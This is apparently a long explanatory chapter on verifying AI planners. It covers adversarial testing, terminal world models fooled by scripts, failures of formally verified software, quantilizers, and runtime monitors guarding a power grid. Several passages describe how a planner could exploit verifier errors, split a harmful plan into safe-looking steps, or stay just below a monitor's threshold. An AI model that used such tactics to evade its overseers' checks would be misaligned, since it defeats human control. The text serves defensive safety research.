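A good attacker looks where failures are likely. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind measured how much this helps in two small simulated tasks. In one, a learned controller drove a car around a randomly generated track and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, a learned controller tried to keep a human-like figure standing from a random starting pose and failed if the figure fell.

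They trained a separate network to predict which starting conditions would cause a failure. The finished controllers failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network learned from earlier versions, which failed more often. The adversarial search then drew a batch of starting conditions at random, ran the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the controller failed. The table gives the median results for five controllers on each task.

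| Task | Random episodes to find a failure | Adversarial episodes | Time with random tests | Time with adversarial search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 2.7 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| Standing | 110,000 | 33 | 77 hours | 6 minutes |

Training the predicting network took another 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for standing. Without the network, a team could easily have concluded that the standing controller never fell. Even a random test of nearly 300,000 episodes, as many as the controller was trained on, would have had less than a 95% chance of finding a failure. Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the situations in which a controller had failed during training. This was often quicker than random testing, but in one case it found no failures, because the controller had learned to handle those situations without becoming safe in general.

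Adversarial tests can also measure a failure rate if the testers correct for how they chose the cases. If the air in the valley is still for 2% of the year and testers choose still air for half of their tests, they test it 25 times as often as it occurs, so each failure in still air counts as one twenty-fifth of a failure. With this correction, Uesato and colleagues could reliably estimate the standing controller's failure rate to within a factor of three after 15,000 episodes, while random testing needed 510,000.

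The same method helped them choose between controllers. They compared 50 versions of the standing controller, but the random tests couldn't rank 36 of them because those versions never failed. The adversarial tests soon eliminated the weakest versions and led to a choice that was more than three times as reliable.

The method works only if weak versions of a system fail in roughly the same way as the final one. Its estimate, like any failure rate, holds only for a fixed distribution of starting conditions. The researchers could let the figure fall thousands of times because it was simulated. Grid engineers would also need a simulator, and it would have to be free of the verifier's errors. As Wang and colleagues note, it would also have to cover the conditions the system will face.

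### Two world models of a computer terminal

Some AI agents type commands into a computer terminal, where a mistaken command can delete files or tie up the machine. Developers have therefore trained world models that an agent could consult to predict what a command will do before running it. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls a confident false approval by a world model a "predictive safety illusion".

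Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) tested this use of world models in *False Prophets*. In one of their examples, a clean-up script is meant to empty a folder whose location is stored in a setting. The world model predicts what the script would do if the setting existed, as it would on a popular service for building software. On the agent's own machine the setting is missing, and the script deletes system programs instead.

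The researchers tested the two publicly available specialised terminal models, Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model. Both are black-box simulators that make predictions without proving them. Each model had to predict everything a script would print and its exit code, a number that shows whether a program finished normally. The researchers then ran the script on an isolated machine, stopping it if it ran for more than 30 seconds or used too much memory, and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the result exactly.

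A free language model wrote the 700 scripts from short descriptions, 100 for each of seven possible sources of error.

| Source of error | Qwen-AgentWorld: exit code / full output | Code World Model: exit code / full output |
|---|---|---|
| Code that resembles a familiar routine but behaves differently | 100% / 91% | 90% / 31% |
| Instructions to the world model, hidden in the script | 100% / 96% | 99% / 55% |
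| Long computations | 72% / 48% | 56% / 31% |
| Results that depend on chance or timing | 94% / 31% | 92% / 9% |
| Recent changes to standard tools | 95% / 41% | 85% / 9% |
| Networks, devices and the clock | 87% / 5% | 93% / 11% |
| Very long output | 87% / 25% | 26% / 16% |
| All scripts | 91% / 48% | 77% / 23% |

A score of 91% for exit codes is only slightly better than the 87% a program would get by always predicting a normal finish, since 612 of the 700 scripts finished normally. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the correct exit code for 97% of the scripts that finished normally but only 49% of the 75 that ran out of time or memory. For Code World Model, the figures were 88% and 1%. Imgrund and colleagues conclude that both models are biased towards predicting success. In a model that checks actions, this bias leads to false approvals.

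The models were especially bad at predicting how long a script would run. When the researchers raised the time limit to an hour, both models underestimated the running time in 95% of cases. About a fifth of the scripts were still running after an hour, yet Code World Model predicted less than a second for 90% of them. On one famously slow calculation, Qwen-AgentWorld gave the correct answer, possibly from memory, when the real machine had not finished after an hour.

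The paper's abstract gives a different 95% figure, the highest rate at which attackers can cause wrong predictions. This seems to come from the scripts involving networks, devices and the clock, where Qwen-AgentWorld predicted only 5% of outputs exactly. It sounds worse than it is, because any mismatch counts as an error, so printing the wrong time of day is scored the same as missing a deleted folder. The model still predicted 87% of the exit codes correctly for those scripts. A world model that gave a range of possible outputs could be sound for many of these scripts without predicting any output exactly.

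In another way, the test was too easy on the models. The researchers chose difficult kinds of script, but they didn't search for scripts that would fool these two models in particular. The results therefore don't measure the failure rate in ordinary use or how well the models resist a determined attacker. Anyone can download both models, test variations in private and submit only one that works. If Qwen-AgentWorld misjudges about half of the scripts that exhaust the machine, finding one that fools it might take two attempts.

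Qwen-AgentWorld mostly ignored hidden instructions, perhaps because its training taught it to simulate programs instead of obeying text. But the instructions were simple and nobody had refined them against the model, so this is only limited evidence that it is safe to rely on. KataGo also looked very strong until someone trained an opponent to beat it.

The comparison may be slightly unfair to Code World Model, which had no official instructions for simulating a terminal and used the ones written for its rival. Imgrund and colleagues published no attack on a complete system and knew of no publicly available agent that relied on such a world model. Their results show that the models are unreliable checkers, but not how much harm this would cause in practice.

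They recommend treating both the agent and the world model as untrusted. For example, the real machine can enforce its own limits on time and memory, much as a relay can limit the current on a line whatever the model predicts. However, stopping a legitimate program halfway can leave the system in a bad state. They also suggest giving the world model more information about the machine and generating several predictions, which could reveal that a result depends on chance.

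### Verified systems that failed through their assumptions

Neither terminal model came with a proof. Software with a proof provides better evidence about guaranteed safe AI, because people have used and attacked it for years. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three pieces of research software with machine-checked proofs. Each stores copies of data on several servers and must keep them consistent when messages get lost or a server crashes.

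"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs in three programs that had been proved correct. Eleven were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects each program to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in the specifications. In more than eight months, the study found no bugs in the proved protocols, which are notoriously hard to get right. Mature programs without proofs had many protocol bugs.

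The connecting layer links the proof's model of the world to the real network and disk. One program relied on the network to deliver every message exactly once, but sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. Another deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between destroyed data. Nine of the eleven bugs in this layer could make a server crash or hang.

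Most of these bugs could occur without an attacker. Lost messages, crashes and slow servers happen in ordinary operation, so a long enough trial might have revealed many of the bugs. But one bug let a user hide extra commands inside a single request, which honest users would hardly ever do by accident but an attacker could do at will.

A specification can also be weaker than its readers think. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of one program to disable its protection against carrying out the same request twice, and the program still passed verification. They recommend deliberately adding faults like this to check whether the verifier catches them. Grid engineers could similarly submit a schedule that once overheated a line. The researchers also built tools that test similar assumptions, for example by sending duplicate messages or causing disk errors, and these tools could detect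 13 of the 16 bugs.

Three research programs are a small sample, and the comparison with unproved software doesn't account for the resources spent on each. Jones (2017) objected in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a mailing-list post about the paper, that the fair comparison is with software developed with the same resources but other techniques. Proofs take a lot of skilled work, and the same amount of work spent on testing might also have removed many protocol bugs.

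A flaw in Wi-Fi security shows how an attacker can exploit a gap in a proof even when that gap rarely matters in ordinary use. When a phone joins a network protected by the WPA2 standard, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. Researchers had proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms the identity of both sides. In 2017, when the handshake had been in use for more than a decade, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed how to bypass its protection without learning the key.

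An attacker within radio range blocks the fourth message, so the access point repeats the third. The phone then installs the same key again and resets the counter that makes the encryption of each packet different. Packets encrypted with the same key and counter value can reveal their contents. The proof was still valid, but it didn't specify when a device should install the key. Radio noise sometimes causes the same reinstallation by chance, usually when no attacker is present, so a record of ordinary use would have given little warning.

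The Spectre flaw could do harm only if an attacker exploited it. It affected computers running seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose main job is to keep programs apart. seL4's developers had proved that its code meets its specification, and later that it prevents certain leaks of information between programs. In January 2018 researchers revealed that many processors leak information through timing. To save time, a processor guesses what a program will do next and starts the work early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work leaves traces in its fast memory. Another program can time later operations to detect those traces and work out secret data.

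Spectre doesn't make seL4 calculate anything incorrectly, so an ordinary reliability test would find no failures. It doesn't contradict the proofs either, because they don't cover timing, as the developers had already acknowledged. seL4's users were therefore better placed than WPA2's, because they could look up what the proofs left out. This is the practical benefit of the explicit assumptions that Dalrymple and colleagues want, but the assumptions help only if someone acts on them before an attacker exploits what they leave out.

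### A verified compiler that held up

A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can run, so a bug in the compiler can make a correct program behave wrongly. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They translated each program with several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler's version behaved differently from the others, that compiler probably had a bug.

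"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that found more than 325 bugs. Every compiler in the study silently produced wrong instructions for some valid program, including several that engineers used for safety-critical equipment. The study also tested CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof, but its bugs were in parts that the proof didn't cover.

The proved parts did much better. The study, as quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), reports that the middle-stage bugs found in every other compiler were absent from CompCert. By early 2011, testing that used about six years of processor time had found no wrong translations in its latest version.

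This result is strong evidence for ordinary use, although Csmith left out common features such as text strings and decimal arithmetic. It is less direct evidence about attack, because Csmith generated programs at random and didn't search for weaknesses in CompCert's proof. The proof itself protects against attackers, because it covers every valid program, including any an attacker chooses. The tests add evidence that the proof's definitions of C and of the processor's instructions match reality. Yang and colleagues warn that such definitions are complicated and easy to get wrong.

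Tests could provide similar support for a heating model for the grid, but the engineers' job is harder. A faulty translation does no harm in a laboratory, but engineers can fully test a schedule only by running it on the grid, where a faulty one could do harm.

Passing the same test again is also weaker evidence each time. In 2019 John Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, ran a million tests overnight on LLVM, a widely used compiler, and found no crash or wrong translation. By then, compiler developers had fixed many of the bugs Csmith could find, and any that remained might be triggered only by programs it rarely or never generated. Similarly, a red team that returns every year with the same methods will eventually stop finding errors, even if the model still has some.

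*A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019) reports that programmers disagree about whether compiler bugs found by random testing matter. Some regard every wrong translation as a ticking bomb. Others doubt that these bugs are worth fixing in a mature compiler for non-critical software, since developers' tests and everyday use will probably reveal the serious ones. The second view is reasonable when people write the programs, because they tend to write familiar kinds of code, but a planner searching for cheap schedules may find unfamiliar ones.

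## Using failure rates and attacker models together

Grid engineers can use an average failure rate for errors whose timing the planner can't influence. For example, the planner can't change how often lightning cracks an insulator, so the measured rate is still usable. But the planner does decide when the valley line carries a heavy current, so a rate measured on past schedules is a poor guide to future ones. For errors that depend on the planner's choices, engineers need a limit that holds for every plan.

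A planner can influence when the grid is exposed to an error without causing the error. For example, a planner with access to the weather forecast can schedule heavy current for a still night, even though it can't stop the wind.

| Event or error | What the planner can do about it | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Lightning cracks an insulator | Nothing | Failure rate |
| The wind drops for a few minutes without warning | Nothing | Failure rate |
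| A still night that forecasters predicted | Load the line that night | Limit over all plans |
| A wrong value of h in the valley | Choose the current | Limit over all plans |
| A broken thermometer | Nothing, unless it can tell that the thermometer is broken | Failure rate if it can't tell, otherwise a limit over all plans |

### One model with chance and choice

A single model can include both kinds of event. Chance events get probabilities, and for each of the planner's choices the calculation assumes the option with the highest risk. Let rₙ(s) be the highest possible probability of harm within n steps, starting from state s. Then

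rₙ(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × rₙ₋₁(s′)

The sum runs over every possible next state s′ and averages over nature's random moves, while the maximum is over the planner's choices. In a state that already breaks the specification, r is 1, and in any other state r₀ is 0. This model is a Markov decision process. The planner may have more information than the engineers about h, which is neither random nor chosen. The engineers can give h a range and use the worst value in it, as in a sound over-approximation.

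*Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) uses a Markov decision process to combine fault trees with attack trees, which show the steps an attacker could take. Each accidental failure has a probability, and each attack step has a cost. In one example, disabling either of a system's two components shuts the system down. A component stops working only if it is both faulty and attacked. Each component has a 50% chance of being faulty, and attacking it costs 10. An attacker who has to act before seeing the faults can succeed 75% of the time by attacking both components, at a cost of 20. An attacker who sees the faults first has the same chance of success but spends at most 10, and 7.5 on average.

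What the planner can see also matters on the grid. Suppose the verifier's model omits the sheltered valley, so the verifier approves a heavy current there in any weather. The valley's air is still in 2% of hours. The line has its own cut-off device, which is out of order in one hour in 1,000, and grid rules allow a heavy current for only 88 hours a year. The line overheats if it carries a heavy current in still air while the device is broken. If these conditions arise independently from hour to hour, the risk depends on the planner as follows.

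| Planner | Highest chance of overheating in a year |
|---|---|
| Uses the 88 hours without regard to wind or the device | 0.18% |
| Can see the wind | 8.4% |
| Can see the wind and whether the device works | 16% |
| Can see the wind and switch the device off | Almost 100% |

A safety engineer working from past schedules would put the risk of the line overheating at 0.18%, while a security engineer who assumed the planner could do anything would consider overheating almost certain. The combined model gives figures between these two. It also shows that a simple change, hiding the device's status from the planner, cuts the highest risk from 16% to 8.4%.

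Fault trees and attack trees calculate an OR gate differently, so merging them takes some care. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) points out this difference in its survey of 14 methods for analysing safety and security together. If three independent faults have probabilities of 1%, 2% and 3%, the chance of at least one is about 5.9%. For three attacks with the same chances of success, an attack tree takes the highest, 3%, because it assumes the attacker picks the best one. The 3% also assumes that somebody is attacking, so the lower figure doesn't mean that attacks are less dangerous.

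Kolb and colleagues concluded that researchers still didn't understand well how safety and security interact. The methods they surveyed mostly joined existing diagrams and had no special way to represent conflicts between the two goals. Their standard example of a conflict is a door that traps people in a fire if locked and lets burglars in if unlocked. Later methods have added more detail. For example, *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) puts defences in the same tree as attacks and faults.

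### Misjudging the planner's influence

This division can fail because engineers may think the planner can't influence an error when it can. Memory errors seemed random until the Rowhammer attack showed that a program could cause them. On the grid, a planner that switches a line on and off many times a day could wear out the cut-off device, so the device's failure rate would depend on the schedule.

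Engineers can look for signs of this in the records. If the planner ignored the wind, about two of its 88 heavy-current hours would fall in still air. Ten such hours would be strong evidence that the planner was favouring still air, or that something else, such as heatwaves, linked heavy current to still air. But this check works only for conditions that somebody thought to record.

Setting a limit over all plans for an error the planner can't influence wastes some of the grid's capacity. Using an average rate for an error it can influence could cause a blackout, which is worse. It therefore seems sensible to assume the planner can influence an error unless there is a physical reason it can't.

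### Choosing at random from a trusted distribution

Engineers can also limit how strongly the planner selects for high scores, so that an average failure rate becomes useful again. In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the **quantilizer**. It starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as the schedules that human operators would draw up, ranks the actions by expected score, and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

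The actions in the top fraction have a combined probability of q, so choosing only among them makes each one 1/q times as likely as before. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, states this as a lemma: no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as in the trusted distribution. As long as harm is never negative, it follows that

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the trusted distribution

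If a trusted schedule causes an accident with probability 10⁻⁶ and q is 1%, the quantilizer's risk is at most 10⁻⁴. Picking the best of 100 random schedules has the same limit, by the factor-of-N bound, but the quantilizer's choice is slightly better on average. It beats 99.5% of trusted schedules, compared with 99.0% for the best of 100. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor showed that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better.

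The limit also holds against a planner that anticipates it. Even if the planner knew every error in the world model and put the false approvals at the top of the ranking, their probability would rise by a factor of at most 100. This assumes that the planner controls only the ranking, and that someone else supplies the trusted distribution and makes the random draw.

Repeated choices weaken the protection. Suppose an accident requires three particular decisions in a row, and operators make each one independently with a probability of one in 1,000. Under the trusted distribution, the accident has a probability of one in a billion. A quantilizer that makes a new choice each hour with q at 1% could make each decision 100 times as likely, raising the probability of the accident to one in 1,000. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

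Quantilizers have done fairly well in experiments. Carey compared them with systems that maximised a flawed score and with systems that imitated human players. The tasks were driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing pinball. Quantilizers beat the maximisers on all three. The quantilizer with q at 1% did much better than the imitators at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitators on the other two tasks. Carey also notes that other researchers had independently used the same idea to plan with a learned world model.

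The trusted distribution may be hard to obtain. Operators can't write down the probability of every schedule they might run, so engineers would probably train a model to imitate them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues studied a related safeguard in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024). It penalises an AI agent for departing from an imitation of trusted people. An ideal imitator has to give some probability to actions those people would never take, because in an unfamiliar situation its data don't rule them out. The agent can wait for such a situation and then exploit that probability. More data helps extremely slowly, because simple, unprecedented events keep occurring.

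A quantilizer could have the same problem. On the first day a new undersea cable is in service, an imitator might give a dangerous schedule a probability of one in 1,000 even though no operator would run it. With q at 1%, a quantilizer could then choose that schedule as often as one time in ten. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but the exact version takes too much computation to use. They also trained a language model under this kind of penalty and found that its behaviour was bad, though not catastrophic.

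*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent method that sets the limit from data. It caps how much more likely an action can become than it was under a safe policy. The method starts near the safe policy and loosens the cap as long as the average harm, estimated from the safe policy's records, stays within the user's tolerance. In tests that included medical question answering and molecule design, moderate limits sometimes improved performance, because the system wasted fewer attempts on unusable molecules.

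The guarantee doesn't depend on how the new policy was trained, so it could cover a planner that had learned to exploit a world model. But it assumes the surroundings stay the same, and it needs enough data from the safe policy. A few thousand safe schedules couldn't support a claim about an accident rate of one in a million.

A simpler remedy is to penalise unusual plans. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this when a language model picks the best of N answers, subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer unlike the model's typical ones. This works only if the penalty is large wherever the score is misleading. A planner that can predict the penalty could search for an ordinary-looking plan that exploits an error, so this method is less secure than a quantilizer.

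### Leaving the planner only one answer

Ammann's uniqueness proofs limit selection further, since the planner can only submit the one permitted schedule or decline. Suppose that schedule is a false approval on one day in 10,000. A planner that always answers will do harm on one day in 10,000. A hostile planner could decline on all the other days, but this wouldn't add any harmful days, and operators would soon notice that the planner was useless. The failure rate therefore limits the harm even if the planner knows every error in the model, as long as it can't influence which problems it receives.

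The rule that makes the schedule unique should not favour errors, as a rule that picks the cheapest schedule would. Operators could instead ask for the schedule closest to one they have already run safely. Suppose demand rises by 10 megawatts and two similar power stations can supply it. Minimising the sum of the squared changes in output gives only one answer, 5 megawatts more from each. Uniqueness is easy to prove here because such a sum has a single minimum when the outputs can vary continuously. When stations can only be on or off, two schedules may tie, so the rule needs a way to break ties.

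This rule gives up savings that a bolder schedule might bring. As a compromise, ordinary software could generate eight schedules and let the planner choose one. The planner would then have three bits of choice and could raise the risk by a factor of at most eight. One critic dismissed quantilizers with a similar calculation, arguing that a quantilizer is in practice a perfect optimiser whose strategy has to fit into log₂(1/q) bits, which is just under seven bits for a q of 1%. The comparison seems fair, but such a tight limit is an advantage for a planner that controls only a few settings.

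### Limiting the damage from a false approval

Other measures are meant to keep the false approvals that still occur from doing harm. One is to approve each schedule for only a short time. This does little by itself, because the same systematic fault can cause a false approval every time.

Suppose the valley line is at 60 °C when a new schedule begins. The model predicts that the line will settle at 80 °C, covering about two-thirds of the remaining difference every 15 minutes, but in the sheltered valley it would actually settle at 94 °C. The verifier checks the schedule again every ten minutes, starting from the latest measured temperature.

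| Minutes after the start | Measured temperature | Model's prediction | Verifier's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74 °C | Will rise to 80 °C | Approve |
| 20 | 82 °C | Will fall to 80 °C | Approve |
| 30 | 87 °C | Will fall to 80 °C | Approve |
| 40 | Just under 90 °C | Will fall to 80 °C | Approve |

The line passes 90 °C about a minute later. A planner that anticipated short approvals could also divide a harmful plan into parts that each look safe. Liu and colleagues warn of this in their survey of attacks on world models, because individually safe steps can combine into an unsafe plan.

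A runtime monitor with a four-degree threshold would have caught the error. The model predicted 70 °C at ten minutes, but the thermometer showed 74 °C, so the monitor would have raised the alarm with more than half an hour to spare.

A planner that knows the threshold can try to stay just below it, so engineers should include the threshold in the margin. Suppose the verifier approves only schedules with a predicted temperature of at most 84 °C, and a backup takes over when a reading is four degrees above the prediction. The line can then reach 88 °C before the backup takes over, which leaves two degrees for it to act. In the valley, the gap between reading and prediction grows by less than one degree a minute, so the backup has at least two minutes. With the air at 30 °C, this six-degree margin reduces the line's capacity by about 5%, compared with 11% for the 12-degree margin needed there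 without a monitor.

This protection works against a planner that anticipates it, as long as every vulnerable stretch has a working sensor that the planner can't reach. It fails if the harm comes too quickly. Wang and colleagues describe a robot that loses track of an obstacle hidden from view and then has too little time to stop. Monitors can also fail unnoticed. In August 2003, an alarm system at an Ohio utility stopped working without its operators realising, while power lines sagged into trees. The resulting blackout affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

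The last measure is Ammann's backup controller. If the model predicts that two more steps could take the grid beyond the point where the backup can restore safety, the backup takes over at the next step. This solves the problem of a harmful plan split into safe-looking parts, because the backup must still be able to restore safety after each part.

A planner that anticipates the backup may still operate right at the edge of the recoverable region, where a small error matters most. The engineers therefore need a sound limit on what the backup can handle, and that limit shouldn't depend on the wrong value of h that the verifier used. They also have to consider simultaneous failures. The backup might protect the valley line by cutting its current, which moves the load to other lines. If the same error affects ten lines in a heatwave, cutting the current in all ten could cause the blackout that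 the backup was meant to prevent.

The planner could also trigger the backup on purpose. This would usually be expensive rather than dangerous, but a dishonest electricity trader might profit if the backup always started the same power station. Engineers should therefore assume that others may exploit the backup's predictable response.

### How industries join safety and security

Carmakers use separate standards for accidental failures and attacks. Under ISO 26262, the main safety standard, they rate a hazard partly by how often the relevant driving situation occurs. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard, they rate how feasible an attack is, using factors such as the time, expertise and equipment it would take. Aviation regulators also separate the two, with numerical limits for catastrophic failures and a different process for deliberate electronic interference.

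A cost-minimising planner falls between these standards because it is neither a malfunction with a stable rate nor an intruder with a motive. A safety team might assume that the planner will use the valley line as operators did in the past, while a security team might ignore the planner because it isn't malicious. Someone therefore has to be responsible for the errors it could find.

A **safety case**, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, can help assign that responsibility. Robin Bloomfield and colleagues proposed *security-informed safety cases* in 2013, arguing that an insecure system isn't safe. Engineers review an existing safety case, asking how an attack would affect each claim. For example, a claim that the model and the alarm fail independently would need new evidence if one person could tamper with both. For guaranteed safe AI, engineers could ask how a planner that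 searches for errors would affect each claim.

William Young and Nancy Leveson's STPA-Sec starts from the losses that people want to prevent. Engineers identify control actions that could lead to those losses, then look for every way the system might take them, by accident or because of an attack. On the grid, one such action is sending a heavy current through the valley in still air. A wrong value of h, a falsified weather report or a search for cheap power could each lead to it, so engineers can include the planner in the analysis without first deciding whether it is an attacker. But STPA-Sec doesn't produce a failure rate, so they would still need a model of chance and choice to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

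Researchers have begun to make similar proposals for AI. In 2024 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues argued that people who manage AI risks should consider both safety and security, partly because attackers could bypass the safety training of language models. They observed that the two fields had developed separately and didn't agree on what the two words mean, so they proposed a common framework of definitions.

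More recent work applies this to world models. Wang and colleagues trace accidental failures and attacks through the same six stages, from collecting data to updating the model, but keep their causes separate. They warn that when prediction and evaluation share data or internal representations, one error can affect both. Liu and colleagues list seven properties that a secure world model should have. For example, it should never rank a dangerous future above a safe one, and it should not be confidently wrong, either under attack or when conditions change. The model in the sheltered valley example lacks both properties even without an attacker, because it confidently ranks a cheap schedule that overheats the line above a safe one.
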